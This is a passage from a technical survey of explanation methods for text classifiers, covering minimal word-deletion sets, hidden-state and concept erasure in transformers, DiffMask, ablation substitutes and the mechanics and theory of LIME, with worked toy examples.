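Scores for single words miss redundancy, so Li and colleagues also looked for sets of words. Given a text $e$ with predicted label $L_e$, the task is to find the smallest set $D$ whose removal changes the prediction:

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e.$$

In Toy A, the smallest set of words whose deletion flips the label is "superb" and "wonderful", which both scored 0 under leave-one-out deletion. In Toy B, deleting either "not" or "bad" flips the label, so there are two smallest sets and no reason to prefer one.

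In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost had already defined an explanation in much this way, as a set of words whose removal changes the class when removing any smaller part of the set does not. They argued that a long list of scores still leaves a reader unsure which combination of words led to the decision. Their condition is slightly weaker than Li and colleagues' objective, because a set can have no unnecessary words and still be larger than another set whose removal also changes the class.

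Checking every set of words is impossible in practice for ordinary texts, since a 120-word review has about $10^{36}$ of them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that a closely related problem, which allows adding features as well as deleting them, is NP-complete for multilayer neural networks. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently. The problem is easy for a linear classifier, because one can rank the features by how much each supports the label and change them from the top until the label flips.

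Martens and Provost's search first deletes each word alone. It then takes the deletion that lowers the score most, tries deleting each other word along with it, and continues from the most promising combination so far. This finds a smallest set for linear classifiers but not necessarily for others. Redundancy also hampers this search, because in Toy A all three single deletions leave the output unchanged, so there is no basis for choosing which one to extend.

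Li and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a policy, to choose the words. The procedure for each review is:

1. The policy reads the sentiment network's vector for each word and outputs a probability of removing that word.
2. It draws a decision $z_t$ for each word $t$, with 1 for remove and 0 for keep.
3. The sentiment network, which stays fixed throughout, classifies the remaining words.
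4. The policy gets a reward of $1/|D|$ if the label changed and 0 if it did not, and training makes well-rewarded decisions more likely.

Flipping the label by removing two words earns 0.5, and doing it with ten earns 0.1. The authors subtract a penalty that discourages scattered deletions:

$$\Omega = \gamma \sum_{s} \sum_{t \in s} |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where $s$ runs over the sentences and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum counts the places where a removed word stands next to a kept one. This makes the results easier to read, but the policy no longer looks purely for the smallest set. With $\gamma = 0.1$, removing two separate words from the middle of a sentence earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while removing a three-word phrase earns 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13. The policy would prefer the phrase even though the two words suffice.

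They tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which average 120 words and carry separate ratings from 1 to 5 for service, location, rooms and value. One review praises the room and the staff but complains about the price and the internet charge, so a good classifier has to use different words for different ratings. Because the ratings tend to rise and fall together, the researchers selected for each aspect the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others.

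The policy often removed phrases about the right aspect. For a bidirectional LSTM it had to remove more words than for a memory network (a design that uses attention over words and sentences), and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects. The authors conclude that the memory network is more interpretable. That is possible, but a larger set may only mean that the search did poorly, since the policy isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. The classifiers were also weak. The LSTM's accuracy ranged from 30% for rooms to 51% for location, and a simpler classifier based on word pairs beat it on all four aspects. If a network is nearly undecided between two ratings, deleting almost anything might change its prediction, and a change from 4 to 5 counts as a flip just as a change from 5 to 1 does.

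A document can also have several flipping sets, so a reader who sees only one may not know that others exist, or that they might contain words missing from it. Martens and Provost explained why classifiers had labelled web pages as adult content, allowing up to 30 words per explanation. For a linear classifier, their search succeeded on 84% of the pages, and the smallest sets averaged 15 words. It found an average of 12 equally small sets per page.

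Removing 15 words can leave a text that no one would write, so later counterfactual explanations, which show a minimally changed text with a different label, often replace words instead. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie", and requires the new text to be realistic as well as change the label.

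### Checking against a known rule

Li and colleagues support their scores mostly by showing that the results look sensible, since the top words express opinions and the erased hotel phrases concern the right aspect. This shows that the scores are plausible more than that they are faithful to the network. They did not test the scores on a classifier whose workings they knew in advance. The retraining experiment is a real check, but it tests whether a task needs a dimension, not whether the scores describe the original network correctly.

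Mozer and Smolensky had run such tests on very small networks. In one, the output depended entirely on input A, while inputs B and C were merely correlated with it. The network's weights for A, B and C reflected these correlations, at 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, but the relevance scores were high for A and near zero for B and C. In another test, one hidden unit handled a general rule covering 15 of 16 cases, and a second handled the single exception. A fast gradient-based estimate of relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

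When they replaced the absolute error in that estimate with the squared error, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception. The squared error is almost flat when an output is close to its target, so the 15 well-learned cases contributed little. Dividing by the loss has the opposite effect, giving the best-learned cases the most weight. Li and colleagues did not examine how much this affected their rankings.

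## Erasing hidden states in transformers

Li and colleagues' erasure experiments predate transformers. In a transformer, a hidden state is the vector at a token's position after a given layer. After the first attention layer, the state at a word's position also contains information from other words, and some of the word's information is at other positions. Setting that state to zero therefore removes some information about other words and leaves some about the word itself.

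The two-word text "superb film" is enough to show this. Let the input vectors be (2, 0) for "superb" and (0, 2) for "film", with sentiment in the first number and topic in the second. One attention layer gives equal weight to every word present, so it averages the two vectors to (1, 1). It then adds this average to the vector already at each position:

- "superb": (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1)
- "film": (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3)

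The classifier adds up the first numbers, which gives log-odds of 4 for "positive".

| What the investigator removes | Log-odds afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | |
| The word "superb" | 0 | 4 |
| The word "film" | 4 | 0 |
| The state at "superb" after the layer | 1 | 3 |
| The state at "film" after the layer | 3 | 1 |

When "film" is deleted, the attention layer averages "superb" only with itself. The result is (4, 0) and the log-odds stay the same, so "film" scores 0 under leave-one-out deletion. Erasing the hidden state at the position of "film" gives a score of 1, all of which came from "superb". Zeroing the input vectors before the attention layer would have given the leave-one-out scores, 4 for "superb" and 0 for "film".

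Researchers disagree about how much mixing happens in a real layer. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) compared the size of what the context adds to a vector with the size of what the position keeps. At "film" above, the context's share is 0.25, because the context adds (1, 0) and the position keeps (0, 3). In networks like BERT, which learn by filling in blanked-out words, the share was considerably below 0.5. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) object that the part a position keeps already contains context from earlier layers. Small shares also compound across layers. By a rough calculation, a position that keeps three quarters of its vector in each of twelve layers ends with about 3% of what it started with.

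Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced this movement by damaging part of the input and then restoring the hidden states from the undamaged input at chosen positions. They trained a ten-layer attention-only network on number sequences. In its first layer, restoring a position with damaged input changed the output about 20 times as much as restoring one with intact input. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the intact positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the network makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models showed the same pattern on questions in English, though the layer where the switch occurred varied with the task.

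An experiment on image classifiers comes closer to erasing one word's states. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took an image with a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird, and a matched image without it. At each layer $l$ they replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the matched image, and computed

$$W_l = \frac{\text{fall in output from replacing the states at layer } l}{\text{fall in output from removing the cue from the image}}.$$

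If $W_l$ is 1, local replacement undoes the cue's whole effect. For "superb" in the example above, $W_l$ is 3/4 after one layer. In the image classifiers, the cue's traces first spread beyond its location while $W_l$ was still high. In deeper layers $W_l$ often fell sharply, meaning that replacing the states at the cue's location hardly changed the prediction. If text classifiers behave similarly, erasing a word's state late in the network is a poor measure of the word's effect on the prediction.

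### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues get round part of the problem by removing only what a token passes to others. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Their method, value zeroing, works on one layer at a time:

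1. Record the layer's output vector at every position.
2. Set token $j$'s value vector to zero, keep all the attention weights as they were, and compute the outputs again.
3. Score token $j$'s influence on position $i$ by the cosine distance between the old and new outputs there.

Zeroing the token's whole vector would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention weights. Blocking the token with an attention mask changes the weights too, because its weight is redistributed among the remaining tokens. In "superb film", masking "superb" turns the state at "film" into (0, 4), while value zeroing turns it into (0, 3).

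This gives a table of influences between tokens for each layer. The tables are multiplied together across layers, and the row for the position where the network makes its prediction gives the word scores. Like the omission scores of Kádár and colleagues, these scores have no sign and don't refer to a label. In the example, zeroing either word's value moves the other word's state by a cosine distance of 0.05, although only "superb" affects the label.

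The value zeroing paper tested the method on sentences where grammar makes one word decisive. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the choice between "do" and "does" depends on "pictures". Value zeroing gave such words more weight than the rival methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Value zeroing also had the highest rank correlation with leave-one-out scores of any method compared, but it was only 0.26 for a pretrained BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task, so the two methods often order the words differently. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses value zeroing to measure how much each cue word shapes a target word's vector in each layer, which is closer to what the method directly measures than a score combined across layers.

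Results on larger models are mixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares scoring methods on the language models Llama and Mistral. One test keeps mostly high-scoring tokens and measures how well the output survives. Value zeroing did better than random scores on both models (0.495 vs. 0.427 and 0.463 vs. 0.365). A second test removes mostly high-scoring tokens and measures how far the output shifts. On this test, value zeroing did about as well as random scores (0.766 vs. 0.779 on one model and 0.516 vs. 0.499 on the other). Both tests let the attention weights change after each removal, which may disadvantage value zeroing because it holds them fixed.

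### Learned masks

Searching for the smallest set of words that preserves a prediction can mislead even when the search is exhaustive. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, trained a network to detect whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The search keeps a single 8, since that digit alone gives the same answer. Yet the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right on nearly every list. The network may still have used an input that can be dropped afterwards, a problem De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias.

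Their method, DiffMask, trains a second network to predict from the hidden states which tokens the classifier can do without:

1. At each layer, a small classifier takes the hidden states up to that layer and votes to keep or mask each token.
2. A token stays only if every layer up to the chosen depth votes to keep it.
3. A learned vector $b$ replaces each masked token, so the new input is $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)b$, where $z_i$ is 1 for keep and 0 for mask.
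4. The original classifier runs on the new input.

Training minimises the number of tokens kept while holding the classifier's output within a set margin of the original. After training, a token's score is the probability that the masking network keeps it. Because the same network masks every text in the dataset, it can't search each text for a subset of tokens that happens to preserve the output. Masks fitted to each text separately again gave results similar to those of exhaustive erasure.

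A variant masks the hidden states themselves, with a separate learned vector for each layer. The two versions can rank the same tokens differently. In a BERT sentiment classifier, the input version could drop the classification token at the start of the text and the separator at the end, both of which BERT adds to every input. But the hidden states at those positions were the most important. The classifier makes its prediction from the classification token's last state, and the separator's position seems to collect information from the sentence. A ranking of hidden states would therefore put two tokens at the top that aren't words from the review.

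The masks preserved the classifier's behaviour. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 37.9% to 38.3% with 46.3% of input tokens masked, and to 38.9% with 67.6% of hidden states masked. On the counting task, where it was known which hidden states mattered, DiffMask's scores for those states matched the right answer. In the sentiment classifier, the input masks kept adjectives and nouns, while determiners, punctuation and pronouns could be masked.

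DiffMask can also show how deep in the network a token becomes dispensable. In a 24-layer question-answering network, the masks dropped a hotel name irrelevant to the question only after 13 to 16 layers. However, the masking network might predict that a token is dispensable from information that the classifier doesn't use in that way. DiffMask's scores also have no sign, so a word that counts against the label can score as highly as one that supports it.

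### What replaces an erased state

Erasing a hidden state raises the same problem as removing a word, because the later layers still need a vector at that position. Li and Janson compare several substitutes.

| Substitute | What the later layers receive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The network may never produce such a vector |
| Mean | The average value over a dataset | The average may not resemble any real case |
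| Resampled value | The value from a random other input | It brings in information about that input |
| Counterfactual value | The value from a matched text with the relevant detail changed | Someone has to write the matched text |
| Learned constant | One vector, chosen to do the least harm on average | It requires training |

Replacing a hidden state with a substitute value can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion is the loss of information the original value carried. Spoofing is damage from the substitute itself, which can make the network process the text as if it were a different one or push later layers into states that didn't occur in training. An importance score should measure only deletion.

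Their learned constant, which they call optimal ablation, is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X), M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the network's normal output, $M_a(X)$ is its output with the constant $a$ in place of the erased part, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No substitute that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random substitute's expected loss is an average over the losses of fixed values, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values must therefore be spoofing.

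The extra damage was large when they erased attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) and feed-forward blocks in the language model GPT-2-small, on sentences that require it to supply the right name. For the median component, the loss with the learned constant was 11% of the loss with zeros, 33% of the loss with the mean and 18% of the loss with resampled values. The substitute also changed how the components ranked. The rank correlation with results from counterfactual values was 0.59 for zeros, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the learned constant. These figures are for whole components and may not hold for the states at particular words, but they make scores from zeroed states hard to trust without a comparison against another substitute.

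The same substitute can also remove different amounts of signal from different texts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied units that help language models judge whether a statement is true. It placed each substitute on a scale where +1 is the unit's normal value, 0 removes the difference between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the unit's value for the counterpart. A substitute of zero or the dataset mean fell at different points on this scale for different statements. Two erasure scores can therefore differ because one text lost more of the signal, even if the model relied on it equally for both.

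### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states of every word in every text. If the property lies along a direction $w$ of length 1, the simplest edit is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

which leaves nothing of $h$ along $w$. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until prediction fails. Mean projection instead takes one direction per class, from the average vector of the other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE removes all the information that a linear classifier could use, with a mathematical guarantee, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

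Amnesic probing uses such an edit to test whether a network relies on a property. The investigator erases the property, measures the fall in performance, and compares it with the fall from erasing the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show why the comparison is necessary. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before they erased fine-grained part of speech.

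| Method | Directions erased | Accuracy without part of speech | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Random erasure reduced accuracy even more than INLP did, so the large drop after INLP isn't evidence that BERT needs part of speech. The other two methods give much better evidence. Adding the correct part-of-speech labels back to the vectors also returned accuracy to about 97%.

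Neither result ranks the words of a text. Concept erasure gives one number per property, averaged over a dataset, and it edits the hidden states of "the" and "superb" alike. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, used LEACE to erase negation from BERT. Erasing it at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but erasing it at some other layers raised accuracy. This shows that negation matters at layer 6, but not whether the "not" in a particular sentence changed its label.

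Erasing a whole neuron to remove one concept can also affect others, since one neuron often responds to several. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that partial damping usually removed a concept more selectively than full zeroing.

### Whether erased information is gone

Erased information can survive elsewhere in a network, as in Jiang's experiments. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in a transformer that estimates galaxies' redshift, a proxy for distance. One attention head in the first layer gave the best linear prediction of how spread out a galaxy looks, yet removing that head had a negligible effect on the redshift estimate. The network did use the property, because replacing each galaxy's image with a compact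 blob of the same brightness lowered R-squared from 0.931 to 0.556, but other heads carried the same information. When the researchers instead erased the property from the layer's output, a linear probe could recover it one layer later. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so later layers may be able to rebuild a property from nonlinear traces.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied networks small enough to trace each feature directly. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one line, then trained the network to stop reporting B. The chance that its output ranked an input with B above one without it fell to 0.505, about the same as guessing. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised this to 0.815, so B was still in the network but hidden from its output. Erasing B with LEACE made it linearly undetectable but roughly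 doubled the error on A. An erasure score for B would therefore include damage to A.

Later parts of a network can also change their contributions after an erasure, an effect known as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this apparent repair comes from units that were already opposing the erased signal. In four language models, they varied the strength of the signal in steps and measured each later unit's contribution,

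$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the position on their scale and $\gamma_r$ is the unit's response to the signal. Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably along such a line. Fifty-two of them had a negative $\gamma_r$, so they pushed against the signal in the intact network and stopped pushing when it disappeared.

Suppose one unit adds 5 to the log-odds and a later unit subtracts 2 in response. Erasing the first unit lowers the log-odds by only 3, which understates its direct contribution.

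Opposition may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a 2026 paper, removed ten information-retrieving attention heads from the language model Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that suppress copying lost almost all their strength, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account. Backup heads also contributed more. But removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to those backup heads didn't reproduce the increase, so it must depend on a less direct route.

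### Questions that need access to the network

Erasing hidden states can show where a classifier combines words, which deleting words from the input can't. For example, it can test whether a word's influence is still at its own position after layer 3, or whether the final prediction depends on information collected at a separator. Concept erasure can test whether a classifier relies on negation in general, which is hard to test by deletion because removing "not" also changes the sentence's length and grammar.

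Like erasing vector dimensions, all these methods require access to the network's internals, so they can't be used on an online service that returns only labels and probabilities.

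## LIME: random deletions and a weighted linear fit

Like leave-one-out deletion, LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, but it removes many words at once. It then fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to predict the classifier's output from which words remain in the text. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the words' scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME more generally than this. The surrogate can be any model simple enough for a person to read, such as a small decision tree, as long as it approximates the classifier well near the text being explained. For text, they chose a linear model with a limited number of words, and their software package, also called LIME, does much the same.

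### How the software works

With its default settings, the package follows these steps:

1. List the $d$ distinct words in the text.
2. Draw a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, with every number equally likely.
3. Draw $s$ of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
4. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability of the chosen label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 5,000 texts, counting the original as one of them.
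6. Give each text a weight, which is larger the more of the original words it keeps.
7. Fit the surrogate to the weighted results and report the ten words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The package splits the text at every space and punctuation mark, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". LIME can then delete half of the negation, and it scores the halves separately. It also treats "Good" and "good" as different words.

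By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so the score can't show which occurrence mattered more. Another setting scores each position separately and replaces a removed word with a placeholder. According to the documentation, this setting is only for classifiers that use word order. Most neural networks use word order, so the default is not an obvious choice for them.

By default, the package explains the second label in the classifier's list, whichever label the classifier predicted, so the coefficients are easy to misread. If the labels are listed as "negative, positive", a word with a positive coefficient supports "positive" even when the classifier predicted "negative".

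Every value of $s$ is equally likely, so a copy is missing about half the words on average. For a text with 20 distinct words, about 250 of the 5,000 copies are missing exactly one word, and about 250 have no words left. So only about 5% of LIME's copies are the kind that leave-one-out deletion uses.

### Weights and the linear fit

To compare a shortened text with the original, LIME represents it as a list $z$ with a 1 for each distinct word still present and a 0 for each missing one. The original is a list of ones. The cosine distance between the two lists depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words that are missing:

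$$D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - t}, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the weight and $\nu$ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls as more words are deleted. The default is $\nu = 0.25$, which appears as 25 in the code because the package multiplies distances by 100. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper leaves out the factor of 2, so the same bandwidth gives different weights in the paper's formula and in the software.

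| Share of distinct words missing | Weight at the default bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.0003 |

LIME gives a text that has lost half its words half the weight of the original, so its "local" explanation is fitted over a wide neighbourhood. For a long text, the weighting lowers the average share of missing words only from about 50% to about 30%.

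The surrogate predicts the output $y_i$ for shortened text $i$ as an intercept plus the coefficients of the words it contains. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if text $i$ contains word $j$. This is ridge regression, which means least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The default penalty is $\lambda = 1$. It hardly matters with 5,000 texts, since it shrinks the coefficients by well under 1% in a typical case.

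The code in the LIME repository fits the surrogate twice. It first fits all the words with a penalty of 0.01 and keeps the ten with the largest coefficients, then refits those ten alone with a penalty of 1. If the user asks for six words or fewer, it instead selects them one at a time, each time adding the word that most improves the fit. A word that isn't selected therefore has no score, rather than a score of zero.

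The fit also attributes some of the omitted words' influence to the words that remain. A copy that contains one word tends to be longer, so it probably contains the others too. With equal weights and a long text, each of the ten coefficients gains about a twelfth of the coefficient of every omitted word. The gain is the same for all ten, so it may change their order by absolute size but not their order from most positive to most negative.

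Each coefficient estimates how much the output would change if the word were removed. A post in the repository explains a newsgroup message that a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) labelled as atheist with probability 0.57. "Host" and "NNTP" had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism, so the surrogate predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without them. The post reports that the classifier's real output was close to this.

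Other programs implement LIME with different settings. Interpreto, another explanation library, defaults to 100 perturbed texts, a perturbation probability of 0.5, and the network's raw scores (logits) instead of probabilities. If each word has a separate 0.5 chance of removal, nearly every copy of a long text loses close to half its words, whereas the original package spreads its copies evenly from one missing word to all of them. Without the settings, readers can't tell exactly how a paper computed its "LIME scores".

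### Scores for the two toys

The toy classifiers are small enough that we can fit a surrogate to every possible subset of words, weighting each subset equally. A word's coefficient is then the average output over the subsets that contain it minus the average over those that don't.

| | Average with the word | Average without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy A, "superb" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Toy A, "wonderful" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
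| Toy A, "film" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Toy B, "not" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toy B, "bad" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

In Toy A, the surrogate distinguishes the two words of praise from "film", which leave-one-out deletion could not do. Some of the subsets lack "wonderful", and in those the classifier's output depends entirely on whether "superb" is present.

The result for Toy B is less satisfying because "bad" gets a score of 0 even though it always changes the output. It lowers the output by 0.4 when it stands alone and raises it by 0.4 after "not", and these effects cancel. The scores also depend on the choice of output. In log-odds, the same calculation gives "not" a score of 1.59 and "bad" a score of −0.20.

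Weighting all subsets equally simplifies what the package does. For a two-word text, half of the package's random copies would be empty and have almost no weight, and the full text would appear only once. With the default settings, Toy A's scores would be about 0.33, 0.33 and 0.14, and Toy B's would be about 0.24 for "not" and −0.06 for "bad". "Film" gets 0.14 although it has no effect, because a linear surrogate can't reproduce an "either word is enough" rule and part of its error ends up in that coefficient. Texts this short are an extreme case, though, and the simplified scores are a good guide to longer ones.

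### What the scores converge to

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME experimentally on classifiers simple enough to interpret directly. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) derives LIME's output mathematically. It proves that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. The analysis follows the software's default procedure, except that it omits the step that selects ten words.

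The general formula for these limits is long, but it simplifies when the text has many distinct words and the bandwidth is so large that every sample has nearly the same weight:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ present}]\Big).$$

$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ present}]$ is the classifier's average output over the samples that contain word $j$. A word scores highly if its average is well above the typical average for words in the text.

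A classifier that outputs 1 if "superb" is present and 0 otherwise shows where the factor of 3 comes from. Its average output is 1 over the samples that contain "superb". Over the samples that contain some other word, the average is 2/3, because a sample that kept one word probably kept many. The difference is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives "superb" the score of 1 it should have. Every other word gets approximately 0. Subtracting the average output without a word from the average with it would instead give each irrelevant word a score of 1/3.

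#### Rules that need several words

The limits are linear in the classifier. If the classifier's output is the sum of two functions, each word's LIME score is the sum of its scores for those functions. A random forest averages its trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees, apart from sampling noise.

Linearity also makes LIME easier to compare with leave-one-out deletion. Each contribution $I(W)$ in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formula appears only when all the words in $W$ are present, and leave-one-out deletion credits the full contribution to every word in $W$. Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply that LIME credits each word with a smaller share, about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$ when $W$ has $p$ words and the bandwidth is large.

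| Words that must all be present | Share of $I(W)$ per word, leave-one-out | LIME, very large bandwidth | LIME, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

These shares apply to long texts. In Toy B, adding half of the +0.8 interaction to each word's own effect gives scores of 0.3 and 0, the same as the fit over all subsets. So if "not bad" were part of a long review whose other words had no effect, LIME's own sampling with a very large bandwidth would give nearly these scores.

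Mardaoui and Garreau tested their formulas on a rule that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". With a large bandwidth and a long review, the shares above give "food" a score of 0.7 and the other two words 0.2 each. It is reasonable for "food" to score highest, since it is enough by itself. In 100 runs of the default software on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the scores clustered around the exact formula's predictions, with high scores for the words in the rule and scores near zero for the rest.

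For the version of LIME for tabular data, there is a proof that an input the model ignores gets a score of exactly 0. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text. A word's small score may therefore come from the fitting procedure alone, as it does for "film" under the default settings.

#### Linear classifiers

A common type of simple text classifier gives each word a fixed weight $\lambda_j$ and multiplies it by the word's TF-IDF value in the text. This value is higher for words that appear often in the text and in few other texts. Software usually rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1. For such a classifier, LIME returns approximately

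$$\beta_j \approx 1.36 \times \lambda_j \times \text{TF-IDF}_j.$$

The factor is above 1 because deleting some words makes the rescaled values of the others larger. The factor is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words by their actual contributions to the output. This is good evidence that LIME works on classifiers of this kind.

The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and a text in which no single word dominates, but its results matched those of the default software on reviews with 29 and 52 distinct words. At a bandwidth of 0.05, it overestimated the size of the scores. The derivation also gives little information about neural networks, where a word's effect depends on the words around it.

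#### A simple attention model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended the analysis to a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. In their set-up, an unknown token takes the place of each removed word, and the output is a score that is above zero for positive reviews. With a single attention head and no repeated words, the limit is approximately proportional to

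$$w \cdot (\alpha_j v_j - \alpha'_j v'_j).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on word $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector, and $w$ holds the weights of the final layer. Primed symbols are the same quantities for an unknown token at the same position. With several heads, the formula averages over them.

LIME's score is thus the word's contribution to the output minus what the unknown token would contribute in its place. A word that contributes about as much as the unknown token scores near zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on it, so LIME's scores also depend on the choice of replacement.

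The result also shows why LIME's scores can differ from the attention weights, which some researchers use directly as explanations. Attention weights leave out $w$, and they are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a label. If a word's value vector contributes nothing to the final layer's output, the word can have a large attention weight and no effect on the prediction. In one review, the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and the gradient methods did not. LIME also showed that "questionable" counted against a positive label.

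Lopardo and colleagues' proof covers long texts and a large bandwidth. They warn that in real classifiers, which have many layers, approximation errors could accumulate from one layer to the next.

#### How many samples it takes

Mardaoui and Garreau also give a number of samples that is enough to bring the scores close to their limits. It grows in proportion to

$$d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}.$$

At the default bandwidth, the exponential is $e^{160}$, or about $10^{69}$. For a text with 30 distinct words, the whole expression exceeds $10^{82}$, which is more classifier runs than anyone could perform.

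This is an upper bound on the number of samples needed, so LIME may need fewer. The proof assumes the worst case at several steps, and the authors suspect that the true dependence on $d$ is weaker. In their experiments, 5,000 samples were enough for the scores to cluster around the predicted values, and going from 29 to 52 distinct words made no visible difference. With only 50 samples, the scores varied widely from run to run. The theory is therefore much more useful for understanding what LIME estimates than for choosing a sample size.

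### The effect of the bandwidth

Convergence is less reassuring because the value a score converges to depends on the bandwidth, which is an arbitrary setting. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text at different bandwidths. It was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, also contains a warning that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

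A sign change like this can happen when a word's effect depends on another word. Suppose a long review contains "not funny" and none of its other words matter. Suppose also that "funny" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.45 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.35 when "not" is present. The interaction between the two words is then −0.8.

| Method | Score for "funny" |
|---|---|
| LIME, very large bandwidth | 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.8 = +0.05 |
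| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.45 − 0.63 × 0.8 = −0.05 |
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0.45 − 0.8 = −0.35 |

A large bandwidth gives substantial weight to samples with "not" deleted, where "funny" is praise, while a smaller one puts most of the weight on samples that still contain both words. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, LIME's score approaches the leave-one-out score, provided there are enough samples.

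The drawback of a small bandwidth is that it gives most samples almost no weight. At 0.05, a text with half its words missing has a weight below one ten-millionth, so the fit depends mostly on the few texts that lost only a small share of their words. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the scores varied more between runs at this setting.

The bandwidth doesn't always matter this much. For the "food" rule, the scores changed slightly between bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35, but the order of the words stayed the same. A user can't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to rerun LIME with a few bandwidths and distrust any word whose sign or rank changes. The classifier's outputs on the shortened texts don't depend on the bandwidth, so software that stores them can repeat the fit without new model calls.

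### How well the surrogate fits

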